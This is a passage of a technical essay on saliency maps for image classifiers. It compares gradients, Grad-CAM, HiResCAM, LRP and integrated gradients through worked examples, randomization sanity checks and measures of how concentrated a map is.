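A network with a single input pixel and the score $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ illustrates saturation, because the score rises with brightness until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. If the pixel has the value 2, its gradient is 0, so the gradient map leaves it blank even though turning it black lowers the score from 1 to 0. Input×gradient, which Adebayo and colleagues mention as a possible remedy for saturation, also gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. LRP-0 gives 0 too, because all the relevance stays with the bias. Integrated gradients correctly gives the pixel $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from black to 2 and 0 for the second. Grad-CAM fails in the same way as the gradient if the score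 is flat with respect to the feature maps it uses.

The softmax also makes the gradient of a class probability nearly vanish when the prediction is confident. The derivative of the probability with respect to that class's logit is $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and only 0.001 at 99.9%.

The opposite problem is a gradient that changes too fast. Two ReLUs can form a tent-shaped function, $t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Feeding the output into another such layer gives two tents, and ten layers give 512. The score stays between 0 and 1 but consists of 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. If $x$ is a pixel value with 256 grey levels, a change of about a quarter of one level is enough to flip the sign of the gradient.

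Trained networks are less regular than this, but David Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients in deep ReLU networks come to resemble white noise, a problem they named "shattered gradients". Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the noise also affects input×gradient and, to a lesser degree, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The gradient is still the true slope of the function, but because the function is jagged, its slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes to the input.

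### Adding the same function to every logit

Explaining logits avoids the flat stretch of the softmax but brings in an ambiguity. Suppose someone adds the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(S_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c$$

The gradient of the logit, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient map can look like almost anything while the classifier's probabilities stay the same for every image. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret used this argument to question whether logit gradients show how a network tells classes apart.

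In the four-pixel network, let $g$ be ten times the value of pixel 3. That pixel is black in the example image, so even the logits don't change for that image. But the signed gradient changes from $(1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1.5, -0.5, 10.5, 0.5)$, so the map now marks pixel 3 as by far the most important.

Grad-CAM and LRP also start from the logit, so they have the same problem. In the four-pixel network, the second class had weights −3 and 1, and its Grad-CAM map was 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If we add 10 to the weight of the sum filter for both classes, both logits rise by 30 and the probabilities don't change. But the Grad-CAM map for the second class becomes 19 on the left and 11 on the right, so the left half, which counted against the class, now appears as the strongest evidence for it.

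A large term $g$ common to all the logits is probably rare in ordinary classifiers unless someone adds it deliberately. In plain gradient descent on the usual training loss, the updates to the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, so training doesn't build up a common part there. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks any common part in the random starting weights. Computing the saliency map for the difference between two logits, or for a class's log probability, removes the ambiguity because $g$ cancels in both.

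### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, so a feature map counts in the same way at every position. Many networks don't work like that. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the averaging can make the map highlight places the model did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

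$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. To see the difference, replace the pooling layer of the four-pixel network with a dense layer that has a separate weight for every cell. The difference map is $(2, 0)$, with weights 1 and 1, and the sum map is $(4, 2)$, with weights −1 and 3. The score is $2 + 0 - 4 + 6 = 4$.

| | Left cell | Right cell |
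|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| HiResCAM | −2 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |

Grad-CAM gives the left half three times the value of the right half, but blanking the left half raises the score from 4 to 6. The network subtracts this feature on the left and adds it on the right, which the sum map's average weight of +1 does not show.

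Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM correctly shows each cell's contribution to the class score in any convolutional network that ends in one dense layer. In such a network, the gradient with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so HiResCAM shows the terms that the network adds up to get the score, apart from the bias.

If the network averages each feature map before the dense layer, as the original four-pixel network does, Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map, up to a constant factor, at the last convolutional layer. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are built this way, so the objection to Grad-CAM does not apply to them at that layer. For networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what drives the classifier.

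To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They then used 1,449 photos from PASCAL VOC 2012 to compute the distance between each map and the locations the model used. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet. For HiResCAM, it was 0 in every class because the HiResCAM map was the reference. In their example chest CT scans, where the model's task was to detect lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs and Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. On the PASCAL photos, however, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet), so a comparison with the outlines would have favoured the less faithful map.

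The proof applies only to cells of the last feature maps, and in a deep network such a cell can depend on a large part of the image. HiResCAM gives a cell's exact contribution, but the pixels beneath the cell may not be the ones that produced its value.

### When LRP is a gradient in disguise

The last section's example gave the same map for LRP-0 and input×gradient, and a short calculation shows why. Write the relevance of every neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. If $z_k$ is the sum that enters the neuron, the ε rule becomes

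$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k + \epsilon}\,c_k$$

Ordinary backpropagation uses the same formula, with the slope of the activation function in place of the fraction. For a ReLU and $\epsilon = 0$, the slope and the fraction are equal: both are 1 for an active neuron, where $a_k = z_k$, and 0 for an inactive one. The factors $c$ are then gradients, and the relevance of a pixel is its value times its gradient. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Marco Ancona and colleagues showed this equivalence between LRP-ε and input×gradient for ReLU networks without biases.

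With a positive $\epsilon$, the result is input×gradient with a damping factor at each neuron, which mostly weakens paths through weakly active neurons. At $\epsilon = 1$, a neuron with activation 2 passes on two thirds of the signal, and a neuron with activation 100 passes on 99%.

LRP-ε and the gradient differ more with other activation functions. At an input of 3, tanh has nearly levelled off at 1, so its slope is only 0.01, but its output divided by its input is 0.33. LRP-ε uses this ratio in place of the slope, so it passes on a good part of the signal that saturation would remove from the gradient.

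### Why LRP-z+ loses the upper layers

LRP-z+ has a different weakness from gradients. Every LRP rule multiplies the relevance at one layer by a matrix to get the relevance at the layer below, so a full backward pass applies a series of these matrices. In the notation of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), a rule conserves relevance if every column of each matrix sums to 1. Under LRP-z+, the entries are also nonnegative, so each column shows what fraction of one upper-layer neuron's relevance goes to each neuron in the layer below.

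Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it splits into $(0.7, 0.3)$ one layer down, and if it all starts at the second, it splits into $(0.4, 0.6)$. After two layers the results are $(0.61, 0.39)$ and $(0.52, 0.48)$, and after five layers they are $(0.572, 0.428)$ and $(0.570, 0.430)$. Each layer averages the relevance from the layer above, which shrinks the difference between the two results, here by 70% per layer.

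Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove a general version of this. A product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction:

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ Z_3^+ \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top$$

For any relevance vector $v$ that enters at the top, the result is $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, the fixed map $c$ times a single number. Once the heatmap's colours are rescaled, only the sign of that number matters. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

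Dense layers meet these conditions. Convolutions mix relevance more slowly because each cell passes it only to its neighbours. A 1 by 1 convolution mixes the channels at each position but doesn't move relevance between positions, so convergence happens separately at each one. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters also spread relevance between positions. In ResNet-50, where the last feature maps measure only 7 by 7 cells, Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole map even with a composite of LRP rules.

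Negative entries can prevent convergence, because a sum with negative weights is no longer an average. But the αβ rule still converged in the experiments at its most common setting (α = 2, β = 1). Much larger values of α prevented convergence but gave rather noisy maps. LRP-0 doesn't converge, since it is input×gradient. LRP-γ should fall between LRP-0 and LRP-z+, because it approaches LRP-z+ as γ grows.

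For an intact VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues computed LRP-z+ maps of one photo for "Persian cat" and for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were scaled to the range from 0 to 1, their total absolute difference was 0.000371, so they were practically identical. Only the last layer distinguishes the two classes, and its information was lost as LRP propagated relevance back to the input.

They also tested the convergence directly by putting random relevance vectors into an upper layer and measuring how similar the resulting vectors were in lower layers. Of the methods with modified backpropagation rules that they analysed, only DeepLIFT didn't converge. It compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation.

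### The same function with two LRP maps

The gradient of a logit depends only on how that logit varies with the image, so two networks that compute the same logits in different ways have the same gradient map. This property is called implementation invariance, and most LRP rules lack it.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. One network outputs $x_1$. Another has two hidden ReLU neurons, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and outputs $h_1 - h_2$. Pixel values are never negative here, so the ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and both networks give the same score, $x_1$, for every image.

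| | Direct network | Network with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (2.25, 0) | (1.8, 0.23) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3, 0) | (2.57, 0.43) |
| LRP-z+ | (3, 0) | (2.25, 0.75) |

In the second network, LRP-z+ gives a quarter of the score to pixel 2, which has no effect on the score. The rule ignores the subtraction at the output, assigns the whole score to $h_1$, and then divides it between both pixels. This result could be defended if LRP is meant to describe the network's processing, since the network does process pixel 2. That is a reasonable aim, but then a positive value no longer means that removing the pixel would lower the score.

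This also happens in practice, for example when someone merges batch normalization into a convolution. Grad-CAM can also be affected, because equivalent networks can have different feature maps in the layer it uses.

### Overwriting the weights

Mathematical analysis covers one saliency formula at a time. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for any saliency method, based on the idea that a map which explains what a model has learned should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

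The main version of the test, called cascading randomization, replaces the top layer's weights with random values and computes the map again. It then repeats this for each layer below until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A second version randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. The tests also included smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes).

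They compared the maps before and after with several measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps. They computed it once with the signs of the map and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, the variation and the covariance of the two maps in small patches.
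- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network was randomized. In earlier theoretical work, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why its maps don't depend on trained weights.

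Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. Its SSIM values for Inception v3 were near the top of the chart, as were those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's values were probably high because its maps are smooth and coarse, so two of them can look similar patch by patch even when they mark different places.

Input×gradient and integrated gradients gave contradictory results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and both SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. However, the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, explain that randomization turns the gradient into something like a random vector, and that multiplying the same image by two different random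 vectors produces two similar-looking pictures. The visible digit or bird comes from multiplying by the image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between maps of the original and the randomized Inception network was about half as high.

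As a remedy, Gupta and Arora compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the most extreme score for it. With 1,000 classes and random weights, each pixel has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, so a randomized network's map is almost blank. The method therefore passes the randomization test, but almost any starting map would pass after this filtering, so passing is weak evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

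Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

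A saliency map of an untrained network may look sensible because edges can stand out in it whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine overlapping filter positions are active. In a uniform area, all positions behave alike, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and the gradient changes with it. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

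Sixt and colleagues repeated the test and reported that LRP failed, along with deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation BP, which also use the z+ rule. Among the methods with modified backpropagation rules, they found that only DeepLIFT passed. They count LRP-0 as a gradient method, so this finding doesn't cover it. With LRP-z+, randomizing the last layer sometimes turned the map into its negative. The rank-one theorem predicts this, because a random last layer can change only the number that multiplies the fixed map, including its sign.

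### Is the test fair?

Binder and colleagues noticed that the methods which fail this test can do well when one covers parts of the image and measures the effect. In their experiment with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients. They argue that the randomization test is at fault. (Binder, Montavon and Samek also helped to develop LRP, so they have a stake in the matter, but one can check their arguments.)

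Their main objection concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and almost nothing is left. With variances of 0.01 and the customary $C_2 = 0.0009$, the factor is about 0.04. Low similarity counts as success, so a random number generator that ignores both the image and the model gets close to the best possible score. The shattered gradient benefits from the same effect. A noisy method may get a better score than a smooth one just because it is noisy.

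Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same under cascading randomization, which starts at the top layer and at first leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether or not their weights are trained. The lake should therefore be blank in the maps made before and after randomization. When they randomized everything above layer 12 in VGG-16 with five different random seeds, the lake, the grass and the skin stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, while contours such as the outline of a fish stayed visible. They add that feature maps with large values are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the layers above them are random.

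Randomizing a layer sometimes hardly changes the model's output. ResNets have skip connections, which carry the output of one block past the next, so information can bypass a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones. If the output is nearly the same, a faithful map should be too, but it would score worse on the test because of that similarity.

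These objections show that the similarity scores can't rank methods, but they don't account for every method's failure. The argument about lower layers no longer applies once the randomization has reached the lowest layer, and guided backpropagation's maps hadn't changed even then. That argument also doesn't explain the results for the cat and the spaniel, because that network's weights weren't randomized and only the class was different.

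### VGG-16 in 2026

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) ran a smaller version of the test to check three new methods, SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. They replaced the weights of VGG-16's last three layers, all dense, with random values and averaged the similarities over a set of ImageNet photos. All three methods rewrite the trained network as the difference of two networks without negative weights, which leaves its output unchanged. SplitLRP, the most closely related to LRP, then applies the ε rule to the rewritten network. Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues and use the test only as an additional check.

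| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Input×gradient | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.688 | 0.123 | 0.417 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |

Low values mean that the map changed. The order of the methods depends heavily on the measure. The gradient changed most by HOG, while input×gradient changed most by Spearman. The gradient's higher Spearman value probably comes from the use of absolute values, which leaves no signs that could change. By SSIM alone, SplitLRP would seem to depend more on the trained weights than DeepLIFT does, but SplitLRP's ranking of the pixels hardly changed.

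Zimmermann and Loho attribute the SplitLRP result to the non-negative weights, which make gradients explode, so changes in the last layers barely affect the relevance. The rank-one theorem provides a closely related explanation, since the ε rule behaves much like LRP-z+ on a network without negative weights. But SplitLRP is an unusual variant, and the experiment didn't test standard LRP or Grad-CAM, so it doesn't establish how either would perform on VGG-16.

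The same SplitLRP maps placed their highest value inside the correct object in 87.1% of the photos. A map can therefore locate the object reliably even if it is almost independent of the three layers that turn features into a class.

### What a pass is worth

If someone replaces all of a classifier's weights with random values and the saliency map stays the same even though the predictions become useless, the map can't help us find out what the classifier has learned. This conclusion is weaker if only a few layers are randomized or the output barely changes.

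Passing the weight randomization test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A method that gave the most important pixels the lowest values would pass whenever the correct method did, because reversing two rankings leaves their Spearman correlation unchanged. Similarly, the gradient map of the four-pixel network with ten times pixel 3 added to each logit would change if the weights were randomized, but it gives its highest value to a pixel that has little to do with the choice between the classes.

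The randomization test and the covering experiment of Binder and colleagues can conflict because most photos show one object, and a good classifier mostly uses that object. A method that only traces the object's edges will then mark pixels that matter, even if it ignores the classifier. It will mark the wrong pixels when the classifier relies on something else, such as the lawn around a dog, which is when a developer most needs the map.

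## How concentrated the maps are

There are several ways to measure how concentrated a map is, and they can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

### Entropy, Gini and file size

The entropy of a map treats each pixel's value as a share of the total. If $R_i$ is the value of pixel $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

The entropy $H$ of a saliency map is 0 bits if one pixel has all the saliency and $\log_2 N$ bits if all $N$ pixels have the same value. The number of pixels that share the total saliency is roughly $2^H$.

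In the four-pixel example, the maximum entropy is 2 bits. The absolute gradient has an entropy of 1.79 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 3.5 pixels. Grad-CAM has 1.72 bits (3.3 pixels) and LRP-0 has 1.04 bits (2.1 pixels). The actual drops from removing each pixel, $(3.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, have an entropy of 1.16 bits, so LRP-0 is slightly more concentrated than the effects it ought to show.

Papers that report "sparseness" usually mean the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$,

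$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - N - 1)\,a_{(i)}}{N \sum_i a_{(i)}}$$

It is 0 for an even map and close to 1 if a single pixel out of many holds everything.

Two other measures come from image processing. Histogram entropy is the entropy of the pixel counts at each grey level. Compressed file size indicates how regular a map is, because PNG and JPEG need less space for a regular picture than for an irregular one.

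| Map | Absolute values | Entropy | Gini | Histogram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 1.72 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LRP-0 | 4.5, 0.5, 0, 1 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 2.00 |

Histogram entropy reverses the order, because LRP-0 gives four different values and the gradient only two. A uniform grey map would have a histogram entropy of 0 and a tiny file, although it is as dispersed as a map can be. Histogram entropy and file size therefore measure how visually complex a map is, rather than how much of the image it covers.

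Entropy and Gini can also rank maps differently. The map $(12, 1, 1, 1)$ has a Gini coefficient of 0.55 and an entropy of 1.04 bits, while $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ has 0.50 and 1 bit. The map with the tall peak is therefore more concentrated by Gini but less concentrated by entropy than the map with the empty background. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern for two variants of integrated gradients. One variant, IDGI, put its value into a few extremely bright pixels over a noisy background and scored well on Gini. The other had a quiet background without such peaks and scored better on entropy and compressibility.

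Entropy, Gini and histogram entropy all stay the same if someone shuffles the pixels, so they can't distinguish a bright patch from the same values scattered over the image. *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability* (Schöttl, 2020) proposes three measures for Grad-CAM maps. The CAM entropy is the formula above with natural logarithms. The CAM ellipsoidal area is $\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the cells' positions, weighted by their shares of the map. It measures the size of an ellipse around most of the map's value, and is the only one of the three that depends on position. It fails when all the value lies on a straight line, because the area is then 0 however long the line is. The CAM dispersion is $\sigma^2/\mu^2$, the variance of the cell values divided by the square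 of their mean.

"CAM dispersion" is an unfortunate name, because a high value means strong contrast between cells and so a more distinct map. A uniform map scores 0, though in ordinary usage it would be the dispersed one.

### File sizes in 2015

Samek and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2015, with heatmaps of 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They held that a good heatmap should be as sparse and non-random as possible, and used file size as a secondary check on quality. The three methods were the gradient, LRP, and deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activations back to the pixels. These are the average sizes in kilobytes:

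| Dataset | Format | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012 (objects) | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| MIT Places (scenes) | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| ILSVRC2012 (objects) | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |

The methods ranked in the same order for nearly every image, and also when entropy was measured with MATLAB's entropy function, which uses the histogram of grey levels. LRP also came first in the masking test.

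The LRP files for ILSVRC2012 were 13% smaller than the gradient files as PNG and 41% smaller as JPEG. JPEG compresses smooth areas well and isolated specks poorly, so the larger gap suggests that the gradient maps differed mainly in their pixel-level noise. This is consistent with the shattered gradients of deep ReLU networks. The file sizes don't establish that LRP marked a smaller part of the image, and the LRP files were practically the same size for objects and for whole scenes. Grad-CAM came out the following year, so the comparison doesn't include it.

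### Scores that include Grad-CAM

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, computed a Gini-type score for 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photos. Here are five of the networks:

| Network | Gradient | Input×gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.461 | 0.626 | 0.344 | 0.597 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.640 | 0.677 | 0.406 | 0.706 |
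| Swin-B | 0.593 | 0.711 | 0.297 | 0.461 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.542 | 0.661 | 0.312 | 0.338 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.435 | 0.624 | 0.335 | 0.752 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and the others are transformers of various designs. Grad-CAM maps were more concentrated than gradient maps on six of the eight networks, but Grad-CAM's score ranged from 0.338 to 0.752. AttnLRP, which extends LRP to attention layers, had suitable rules only for ViT-B/16. Its score there was 0.692, between those of input×gradient and Grad-CAM.

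The gradient's Gini coefficient of 0.46 is hardly evidence that its maps highlight anything in particular, because random noise would score nearly as high. If every pixel of a map were the absolute value of an independent draw from a bell curve centered on zero, the coefficient would be about 0.41.

Input×gradient scored higher than the gradient on all eight networks, probably at least partly because multiplying by the photo brings the map's values close to zero at pixels near the average colour. SmoothGrad scored lower than the gradient on all eight, even though people adopted it because its maps look cleaner. Its averaging removes the specks but also lowers the peaks and fills in the gaps between them.

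Nishankar and colleagues warn that their score reflects resolution as well as concentration, since Grad-CAM enlarges a 7 by 7 grid and the gradient has a value for every pixel. The effect of resolution depends on the measure. In the four-pixel example, copying the two Grad-CAM cells $(4, 1)$ onto four pixels leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.30, and bilinear enlargement lowers it to 0.26. But copying raises the entropy from 0.72 to 1.72 bits. Copying a 7 by 7 map onto 224 by 224 pixels adds 10 bits, so the enlarged map's entropy is at least 10 bits, and the maximum is 15.6.

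A fairer comparison first sums the pixel map over the same cells. LRP-0 then gives $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$ for the left cell and $0 + 1 = 1$ for the right one. These values match the Grad-CAM map exactly, so the large difference in entropy between the two methods disappears.

For a comparison of Grad-CAM with standard LRP there is a study of satellite and aerial images. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, trained ResNets on three such datasets and scored the maps of 1,024 test images from each. They used LRP-γ in the first third of the network, LRP-ε in the second and LRP-0 in the last. Higher means more concentrated in every column, including the entropy columns, where they turned the scale around:

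| Dataset | Gini, Grad-CAM | Gini, LRP | Entropy score, Grad-CAM | Entropy score, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DeepGlobe | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

On all three datasets, LRP maps are more concentrated than Grad-CAM maps by Gini but less concentrated by entropy. This is probably because LRP maps have a few strong peaks and weak values over most of the frame, while Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets part of the frame to exactly zero. That would be the contrast between $(12, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ on a larger scale. A paper could therefore report either method as more concentrated, depending on which measure it used.

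The network also has a large influence on how concentrated the maps are. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found the sparsest Grad-CAM maps in VGG-16 and the least sparse in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. As training raised the accuracy of VGG-16, and to a lesser degree of ResNet-50, their Grad-CAM maps became sparser. Schöttl trained a ResNet-50 with two new dense layers to produce concentrated maps by adding the CAM entropy to the loss, at a deliberately high weight. The average ellipsoidal area fell by 20% and the dispersion rose sixfold, but the model lost some accuracy. So a concentrated map may reflect the model's training as much as the saliency method.

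A high concentration score doesn't mean that the bright area matters to the classifier. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM got its highest score on EfficientViT-B2, where its maps often missed the object and lit up corners and background. *NObSP* (2026) similarly reports that Eigen-CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps, had the most concentrated maps among the CAM methods but did worst when the experimenters deleted the marked regions.

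### Scattered pixels and smooth blobs

A gradient map usually has single bright pixels scattered across the image, while a Grad-CAM map usually has one soft patch that can't be smaller than a grid cell. The two maps can have the same entropy, but they need different fixes. Averaging over noisy copies of the image helps with the scattered pixels but doesn't shrink the patch, which requires a finer grid.

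In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, Toda and Okura (2019) trained a network based on Inception v3 to recognize crop diseases. They marked the lesions by hand in example images of three diseases and compared different maps of the same leaves by eye. The gradient and integrated gradients maps had noisy backgrounds. Grad-CAM covered the leaf broadly at the last convolutional layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, and marked the lesions more sharply at much shallower layers, which have finer grids.

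This goes against the advice to use the last layer, but leaf lesions, unlike dogs and cats, can be recognised mostly by colour and texture, which early layers can detect. Toda and Okura removed all the layers after one in the middle of the network and retrained the rest. Accuracy was 97.14%, compared with 97.15% before, so the network hardly needed its deep layers for this task.

They treat the marks in the background as a lack of precision, but some may reflect something the network uses. When they visualized the neurons that contributed most to a diagnosis of tomato early blight, the textures included the purple and blue of the backdrop as well as the yellow and brown of the lesions. If the network uses the backdrop, a map that leaves it blank is too concentrated.

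In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) gave MobileNet v3 two artificial photos of a lion, one in its natural habitat and one on a city block. The network confidently classified the first as a lion and the second as a chow chow, a breed of dog. For the city photo, the LRP map was strongest on the animal but spread over the street, a van and the buildings. The Grad-CAM map stayed closer to the animal, although it was less focused than for the habitat photo.

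Rohlfs concludes that the network narrows its focus by the last convolutional layer. But a cell in that layer can depend on a large part of the image, so a bright cell over the lion may also contain information about the van. Since the setting changed along with the answer, the wide LRP map might explain the mistake better. Painting over the van and the buildings could have tested this.

### How processing changes the picture

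Between the formula and the printed heatmap there are usually several steps that change how sharp the map looks. Applied to the LRP-0 map of the four-pixel network, which was $(4.5, -0.5, 0, 1)$, some common ones have these effects:

| Processing | Result | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4.5, 0.5, 0, 1 | 1.04 |
| Positive values only | 4.5, 0, 0, 1 | 0.68 |
| Absolute values, squared | 20.25, 0.25, 0, 1 | 0.36 |
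| Absolute values, clipped at 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 1 | 1.52 |
| Absolute values, averaged with neighbouring pixels | 2.5, 1.67, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.69 |

The entropies from one LRP map span a wider range than the entropies across the three methods. Without clipping, a single extreme pixel can take up the whole colour scale and leave everything else dark. Clipping makes the map look fuller without changing the relevance.

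Min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, can distort the entropy more. It turns the absolute gradient $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ into $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, so the entropy drops from 1.79 bits to 0 and the most dispersed of the three maps becomes the most concentrated. The effect is small for a gradient map with thousands of pixels, because some of them are already close to zero, but in a Grad-CAM map with a few dozen cells the smallest value can be large.

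Schöttl gives an example with a dog. In the ordinarily trained network, the Grad-CAM values ran from 1.029 to 1.358, so the coldest cell still had 76% of the value of the hottest. Scaled for display, the map went from deep blue to bright red, as if the network had ignored part of the picture. In the network trained for concentration, the values ran from 1.039 to 2.220, a real difference that looks much the same after scaling. (The dispersion he reports for the first map, 0.077, is too high for his formula, which can't exceed about 0.019 for values in that range. It would fit the standard deviation divided by the mean.)

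Scaling each map separately also hides differences between classes. Klotz and colleagues show an aerial image with farmland and a smaller built-up area. The model gave the two classes similar scores, so LRP had about the same total to distribute for each, and the larger farmland area got less per pixel. Values reached 0.02 in the farmland map and 0.18 in the urban map. On a shared colour scale the farmland map would be almost dark, whereas on separate scales both maps look equally strong. Both scalings are valid, but readers need the numbers beside the colour bar to tell which was used.

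### When the map should be spread out

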